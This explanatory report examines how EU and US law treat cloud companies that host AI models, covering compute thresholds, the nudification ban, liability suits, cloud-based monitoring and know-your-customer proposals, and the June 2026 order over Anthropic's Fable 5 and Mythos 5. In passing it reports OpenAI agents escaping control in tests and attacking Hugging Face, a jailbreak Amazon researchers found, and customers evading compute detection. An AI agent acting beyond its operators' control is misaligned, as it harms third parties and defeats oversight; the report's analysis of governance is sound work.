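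A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few fine-tuners are likely to meet this test, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* also covers. In 2025 Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. The retraining was small, so Microsoft probably wouldn't have become the provider under this test, even though it gave the model a new name.

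The one-third rule measures the compute used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. A little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, while a very large run might only teach it another language. The European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

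### The ban on "nudification" apps

On December 2, 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that make any child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which sets different rules for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system meant to make the banned material. It also does so if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce that material without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't added reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it intentionally uses a system to make the material.

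If Google sold its own image generator, the ban would bind it as a provider. If a customer rents Google's servers to run a nudification app, the customer is the provider, and the ban doesn't mention the company that owns the servers. A cloud that runs another developer's image model falls between these cases. The developer appears to be the provider, but the host controls the filters that could stop the images. In the Omnibus, lawmakers suggested that providers who keep effective control of a system could watch for misuse, but they didn't extend this suggestion to hosts.

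The Digital Services Act, an older EU law on online services, fills part of this gap. It generally protects hosting companies from liability for illegal material that customers store with them, but a host can lose that protection if it learns of the material and doesn't act quickly. A cloud that receives a well-founded complaint about a customer's nudification app therefore has good reason to take the app down. It's less clear whether the protection covers images that the cloud's own machines generate on request, since the customer supplied only a prompt.

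According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission sent its first inquiries under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The announcement doesn't mention Google's cloud business. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, so its view of hosts may still change.

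*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3 percent had any moderation. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or were associated with deepfake pornography. Shultz and colleagues want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have a duty to check whom they serve, and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse. The new ban includes neither measure.

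### California and New York

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

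SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that only hosts models, because it hasn't trained one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do train models, but the framework that the law requires a large developer to publish covers only the developer's own models, not the others it hosts.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish its report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, and defines deploying as making a model available to someone else. A very literal reading could require Google to report on Claude. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, since Anthropic would have to supply much of the information in the report, but no court has ruled on it.

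An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties, including identity checks, on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 left those duties out. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

Two narrower California laws do apply to hosts. Under AB 853, from January 2027, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer image, video or audio generators that fail to put a hidden label on their output. This affects Hugging Face more than Bedrock, whose customers mostly run models without downloading them. AB 621 covers companies whose services keep a deepfake pornography site running. A company that receives evidence of what the site does and doesn't cut it off within 30 days is presumed liable.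 This rule is closer to what Shultz and colleagues want than anything in the EU's ban.

Congress could override some of these laws. A White House proposal would replace state AI laws with national standards, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but it had not become law by July 2026.

### If someone sues

A person injured by a hosted model can sue even without a law about AI. In most American states, everyone in the chain that sells a defective product can be liable, even a shop that did nothing wrong. In 2020, in *Bolger v. Amazon*, a California appeals court applied this rule to a laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's site. The court stressed that Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it.

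A model marketplace has a similar role, since it lists the model, bills the customer and often runs the machines. But courts have traditionally treated much software as a service rather than a product. And unlike Amazon's customer, a person hurt by an insurer's chatbot didn't buy anything from the cloud company.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing a cloud company's liability. A mother sued after her son, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims that the app was defectively designed and claims against Google, which had supplied technology and cloud services. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. Google also had much closer ties to Character Technologies' founders than an ordinary host would have.

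A cloud company would probably also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides, such as users' posts on a forum. The host could argue that the developer's model produced the harmful answer. The injured person could reply that the answer didn't exist until the host's machines generated it, and that the developer never saw it. If neither the developer nor the customer wrote the answer, it isn't obvious who other than the host provided it. No federal appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to AI output, let alone to a company that runs someone else's model.

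A new EU directive will give Europeans injured by defective software clearer rights. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product even when people use it through the cloud. The manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence, and so is the maker of a defective component. A digital service that a product needs to work can count as a component, which might include a cloud that runs the model. European courts haven't yet had a chance to consider this.

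### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so the agents probably ran on another company's machines, but Bonta didn't sue a cloud provider.

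Bonta makes two claims, neither of which depends on a law written for AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a danger to rights that the whole community shares. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified.

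The penalties could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $265,000 for 53 incidents. The total could be far larger if the court counted another way, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would probably matter more.

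The duties in this case are to tell the truth about safety and not to endanger the public. The first duty could easily apply to a cloud company. If one told customers it had tested a model when it hadn't, California could bring the same kind of claim. Microsoft's blunt warning about Grok 4 therefore helps customers and gives Microsoft some legal protection.

The nuisance claim would be harder to bring against a host. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Renting servers to a lab seems very different, but a cloud that promoted a model for a use it knew to be dangerous would be acting more like the paint companies. The court in the OpenAI case has not ruled on either claim.

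### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments, with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though the White House lists xAI under SpaceX. Of the four hyperscalers, only Google signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the White House said the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The published commitments concern how each company controls its own work and do not appear to include checking other developers' models. Google will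 therefore need an auditor, but the audit apparently won't have to cover its decision to sell Claude or DeepSeek.

Hosts that didn't sign still benefit a little when a model's developer has promised to submit to audits, as the developers of GPT and Claude on Azure have. No such promise covers Microsoft's own MAI models, Amazon's Ergo, or the Chinese open-weight models that both companies sell.

The accord is voluntary, though Washington is considering giving it legal force. A company that breaks a commitment under it may still be sued. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's public statements about safety, and a state could use a broken commitment in the same way. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle avoid that particular risk because they didn't sign.

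### A boiler in Lyon and a boiler in Los Angeles

Suppose a company in Lyon puts a chatbot on the market after December 9, 2026, to help people repair appliances at home. The company fine-tuned a Chinese developer's open-weight model on repair manuals using an American cloud, and it runs the chatbot on the same cloud. The chatbot tells one customer in Lyon and another in Los Angeles to bypass the safety switch on a boiler, and both are badly burned.

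Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and the Chinese developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is therefore just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. EU law requires the developer to test the model and report serious incidents, even though the developer gives the weights away. SB 53 doesn't apply to anyone in this case.

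The Lyon company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. To become the model's provider, it would have to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 130,000 times what it used. On a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning costs around $42, and reaching the threshold would cost more than $5 million.

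| Party | Duties and liability in the EU | Duties and liability in California |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Must test the original model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | None under SB 53. An injured user could sue, but might struggle to collect |
| American cloud | None as a model provider. Might be liable as the maker of a component | None under SB 53. Might be liable as part of the supply chain |
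| Lyon company | Must tell users they are talking to AI and label its output. Liable for a defective product | An injured user could sue for negligence and perhaps for a defective product |

The customer in Lyon has the simplest case, because the new directive makes the local company liable if its chatbot was defective. The customer in Los Angeles would have to show that the company was careless or persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. A 2025 California law, AB 316, would at least stop the company from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

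If the Lyon company goes bankrupt, both customers will look for someone else to pay. They may be unable to collect from the Chinese developer, and if it supplied the model free of charge and outside its business, the EU directive doesn't cover it. The cloud has plenty of money and a European office, but its liability is the least settled of the three.

The AI Act also didn't require anyone to test the fine-tuned model before it went on sale. The Chinese developer's duties concern the version it released. The Lyon company did too little training to become a model provider, and repair advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The cloud only ran the model. The EU's general consumer safety rules might require the Lyon company to check its chatbot, but it is uncertain how far they apply to software sold on its own.

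The developer must report serious incidents, but it may never hear about these accidents, because the AI Act doesn't require the cloud or the Lyon company to tell it about them. Other companies could keep fine-tuning the same model for similar jobs without learning of the accidents.

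## Can competing clouds act as safety gatekeepers?

A cloud company could do more for safety than the law requires by refusing to serve dangerous customers, much as a bank can refuse to open an account. Few developers can build an advanced AI model without renting computers, so a refusal might stop a dangerous project early. But refusing achieves little if the customer can sign up with another cloud.

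*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies to help enforce rules on frontier AI. Governments already require similar help from airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some away, and from banks, which must keep records and act against illegal transfers. A regulator would have far fewer cloud companies to supervise than banks, because few firms can supply computing on the scale that frontier AI needs.

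The proposal covers rented computing power but not services such as Bedrock that offer ready-made models. Heim and colleagues think the same roles could be useful for those services too.

### Four jobs for a cloud

| Role | What the cloud would do | What it would need | Was it feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and training data from theft | Guarded buildings, network defenses and customers who protect their own accounts | Yes against most criminals, no against the best-funded hackers |
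| Record keeper | Keep track of who used how much computing | Billing and usage records | Yes, clouds already had them |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether they are doing what they reported | Identity documents, measurements from the machines and customers' own declarations | Partly |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules | Control of the machines and clear rules about when to act | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model on rented machines |

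Cloud companies already do much of the security work and record keeping for commercial reasons. After an accident, the records could also help investigators identify who had trained or run the system responsible.

Verifying and enforcing would be a bigger change, and Heim and colleagues want to keep the two separate. For example, a cloud that notices something suspicious might only report it, and a regulator might order a cloud to cut off a customer based on evidence the cloud has never seen. Before clouds could enforce anything, governments would have to decide when a developer may use very large amounts of computing power and who has the authority to stop it. Heim and colleagues also suggest a way for developers to appeal.

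### What a cloud can see without reading customers' data

A cloud's bills show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, so the cloud can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34 percent of their top speed. (The chip's advertised speed suggests that somewhat fewer would be enough.) At that pace, a customer with all of Colossus 1, the SpaceXAI data center that Anthropic rents, could reach the threshold in 18 days. Very few customers rent close to this much, so a cloud can tell from its bills alone that nearly all of them have not reached the threshold.

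Clouds also measure electricity use and network traffic to keep their machines working. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet. In one set of experiments, software that used measurements like these to classify AI work was right 95 percent of the time.

Even 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a cloud checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training runs but also flag 49 other jobs, so most of its warnings would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers what they are doing and investigating further when the measurements are inconclusive. The software would also need regular updates, because training methods change and some customers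 may try to evade detection.

The measurements can't show what is in the training data, whether a lab tested its model for dangerous abilities, or whether the model is dangerous. But a cloud company could use them to tell a regulator that someone is training a very large model. This would be useful because the EU and California both base duties on the amount of computing used in training and otherwise rely heavily on developers to report it.

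Confidential computing might eventually allow more detailed checks. Some chips have a sealed area where a customer can prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing its code or data. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for overseeing frontier models.

### The privacy objection

Usage records can reveal a lot about a customer even if nobody reads its prompts. For example, a sudden rise in computing could show that a lab has started training its next model. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a lab might reasonably worry about giving them more reason to study its work.

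Customers may also distrust the governments that could demand these records. Heim and colleagues note that a Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and that the US government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. If American clouds have to report on foreign customers, some of them may leave.

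Heim and colleagues respond that their scheme would cover only a few very large companies, and that privacy laws such as Europe's mainly protect individuals. Cloud companies could keep most records private and hand them over only when they suspect a violation or the law requires it. For customers in allied countries, a cloud company could report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

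This works fairly well for training runs but less well for hosted models, because a host often has to examine prompts to notice misuse, and many of those prompts contain information about ordinary people. Amazon's customers objected strongly when Anthropic wanted to store their prompts for 30 days.

A cloud provider may also have a reason to overlook a developer's safety problems. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a cloud provider and a developer are the same company or close partners. That describes much of the industry in 2026, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own shares in labs that rent their computers. The paper suggests outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for cloud providers.

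### Know-your-customer rules that never took effect

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that clouds establish who a customer is before providing them with enough computing power to train a frontier model. This "know-your-customer" scheme is still only a proposal. Heim and colleagues describe it as borrowed from banks, which look more closely at risky customers and find out who really owns a company. Egan and Heim also suggested an international body to keep countries' rules consistent, like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering.

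The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on January 29, 2024, that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did so too, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The companies would also have had to report certain foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's export control bureau, BIS, said the rule would allow special measures to restrict malicious hackers' access to American clouds.

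Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the Commerce rule left out American customers, but it was much broader in covering even foreign customers who rented only a small server. A presidential advisory committee had criticized identity checks this broad as ineffective against hackers and harmful to privacy and to American clouds' competitiveness.

The industry also wanted lighter duties. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked the department to let clouds rely on customers' certifications about their own AI models. This would keep compliance costs low, but clouds would verify little if they only collected signed statements.

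The rule rested on two executive orders (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the AI reports but left the 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed but not enacted. No final version appears to have followed.

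Export controls can stop a company from shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country without importing anything. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this kind of remote access. The House passed one version in 2024, which lapsed, and another in January 2026, which still needed the Senate's approval.

### What a refusal costs and what it prevents

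Without a legal duty, a cloud company has to decide for itself whether to turn a customer away. Suppose a risky customer would bring the company 100 in profit, and the company's expected loss from lawsuits and bad publicity over harm the customer might cause is 20. Serving the customer is then worth 80 to the company. If the expected harm to everyone, including the company, is 200, or twice the profit, it would be better overall if nobody served the customer.

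But a rival is willing to host the customer. If the first cloud refuses, it gives up 80, the rival gains the customer, and the expected harm is still 200.

Even a cloud that cared about all the harm as much as its own profit might serve this customer. Serving the customer brings a profit of 100 and harm of 200, for a net of −100. If a refused customer has a 90 percent chance of finding another cloud, refusing brings no profit and an expected harm of 180, for a net of −180. Refusing makes sense only if that chance is below 50 percent.

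The cloud company might add that it would monitor the customer more carefully than a rival would. That may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse, because every cloud company can say the same.

If four clouds are equally likely to win the customer, each expects to make 20 from it. A rule that requires them all to refuse therefore costs each cloud 20 instead of 80, and it prevents all the harm if every cloud complies. If regulators catch a quarter of violations, the fine would have to exceed 320 to outweigh the 80 a cloud makes by cheating.

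Cloud companies could also agree among themselves to refuse certain customers, but competition authorities might treat that as an illegal boycott. This is one reason for a government to set the rule instead.

Liability could work without a list of forbidden customers. If courts made the host pay for 60 percent of the harm, its expected loss would be 120 and it would refuse, whatever its rivals did. Each cloud could then judge its customers using what it knows about them. It could also charge a risky customer more, so that the customer pays for the risk but may still go ahead.

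Liability works badly for rare disasters. An expected harm of 200 might mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of losses worth 200,000. A cloud worth 50,000 can lose at most 50,000, so its own expected loss is at most 50 and it would still accept the customer. This maximum expected loss is even lower for a smaller cloud.

Refusing a risky customer costs a cloud company less when computing capacity is scarce. If the company is sold out and a safe customer who would bring in 90 is waiting, it gains 10 by serving that customer instead of the risky one.

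| Situation | Cloud's gain if it serves the risky customer | Cloud's gain if it refuses | Expected harm if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will accept the customer | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| Every cloud must refuse | 80 minus the expected fine | 0 | 0 if every cloud obeys |
| Hosts pay for 60 percent of the harm | −20 | 0 | 0 if every host can afford to pay |
| The cloud is sold out | 80 | 90 | 200 unless rivals are full too |

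Microsoft was sold out in 2026, so it could probably have replaced a small customer at little cost, but Oracle couldn't easily replace OpenAI.

### How many clouds would have to refuse?

Whether competing clouds can act as safety gatekeepers depends on what the customer wants to do. A customer who wants to run an open-weight model needs only one careless host, and at least 26 companies were hosting Kimi K3 in October. If each company had an 80 percent chance of refusing a particular customer, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 41 percent with four companies and only 0.3 percent with 26. The true figures should be higher, because real companies would often react to the same evidence.

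Only a few companies have sites large enough to train a frontier model, so a developer that loses access to one can't replace it the next day by opening an account elsewhere.

But labs such as Anthropic already rent from several suppliers, so one cloud's refusal would probably delay them without stopping them.

A cloud provider also sees only the part of such a lab's work that it hosts. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep records in the same format and share limited information while protecting customers' privacy.

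Neoclouds make it harder to rely on refusals. They add to the number of sellers, and some of them depend on a single customer. CoreWeave told investors that Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. A company in that position would risk its survival by turning away its main customer, so a refusal would cost it far more than the 100 in the example.

But neoclouds depend on suppliers too. Most of them buy their chips from Nvidia, and Google guaranteed some of the rent on data centers that Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. Governments could use this dependence to influence clouds they don't regulate directly. Heim and colleagues discuss letting countries buy advanced chips only if they oversee their clouds properly. They warn that this policy could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making chips.

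The US government has not taken that route. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A US-only duty to refuse customers would also not cover foreign clouds such as Alibaba's.

### Refusals by a single cloud

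Cloud companies sometimes turn customers away. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month, then came back with another host.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content, so a cloud provider can sometimes learn enough from such records to act. But Microsoft began its review only after the report came out. The Guardian later reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to store it with Amazon.

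### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

The best recent test is the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon told Anthropic about a jailbreak its researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

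The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. Just after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

The order covered only foreigners, but US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no good way to check its users' nationality, and the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

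Amazon said in a status notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions." Reuters published the same statement in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Google's and Microsoft's customers evidently lost access too, since Anthropic later promised to restore it on all three clouds. Less is public about what Google and Microsoft did.

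AWS offered Fable 5 through Bedrock, which Amazon runs, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates. Anthropic could switch off its own platform, but it needed Amazon to remove the model from Bedrock. A host that runs a model can easily cut it off, but Heim and colleagues found that a cloud that only rents out machines couldn't cut off a single model without looking at the customer's code or data.

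Amazon was therefore useful as a tester and enforcer, but it didn't act as an independent gatekeeper. It kept selling Fable 5 after its researchers found the jailbreak. If it had withdrawn the model alone, customers could have bought it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. The government's order worked because it applied to the developer, whose decision took effect on every cloud at once.

Competing clouds are better suited to finding problems than to keeping customers out. If four clouds each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will find it and can warn everybody. But they can keep a customer out only if all four refuse.

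A warning still has to be accurate, and experts disputed Amazon's. Anthropic said the flaws users could find with Fable were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. Andrew Morris, who founded a security company, said Amazon's report was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information," according to GeekWire. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, but the order singled out Anthropic's.

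It is also unclear how much Amazon's warning mattered. GeekWire cites an Axios report that at least five companies raised concerns before the order. The National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, but a company that competes with Anthropic would have had a reason to raise concerns. Officials who rely on such warnings have to allow for both incentives.

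Know-your-customer checks alone probably wouldn't have avoided the worldwide shutdown. They could have helped Amazon identify foreign companies, but the order also covered foreigners working for American companies. A cloud provider that has verified a bank's identity doesn't know the nationality of each employee who uses the bank's account. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule wouldn't have solved this problem.

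The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI, especially when people only send requests to a model on someone else's computer. No court ruled on the question before the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic had found it much easier to cut off a single customer a few weeks earlier. Government officials had approved its list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, these included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was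 no basis for linking it to China.

Mythos had so few customers that officials could look at each one, and no other company could supply it without Anthropic's permission. These are much better conditions for a gatekeeper than a cloud faces with a huge number of customers and many rivals. But the case also shows why a customer should be able to appeal, since it might lose access over a suspicion it considers false.

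After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a plan for a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and a shared set of responses. With such a scale, Amazon's researchers and Anthropic's could at least have compared their judgments of the Fable jailbreak in the same terms. As Bove describes it, the plan doesn't cover which customers a cloud should refuse, and it doesn't mention Oracle or the neoclouds.
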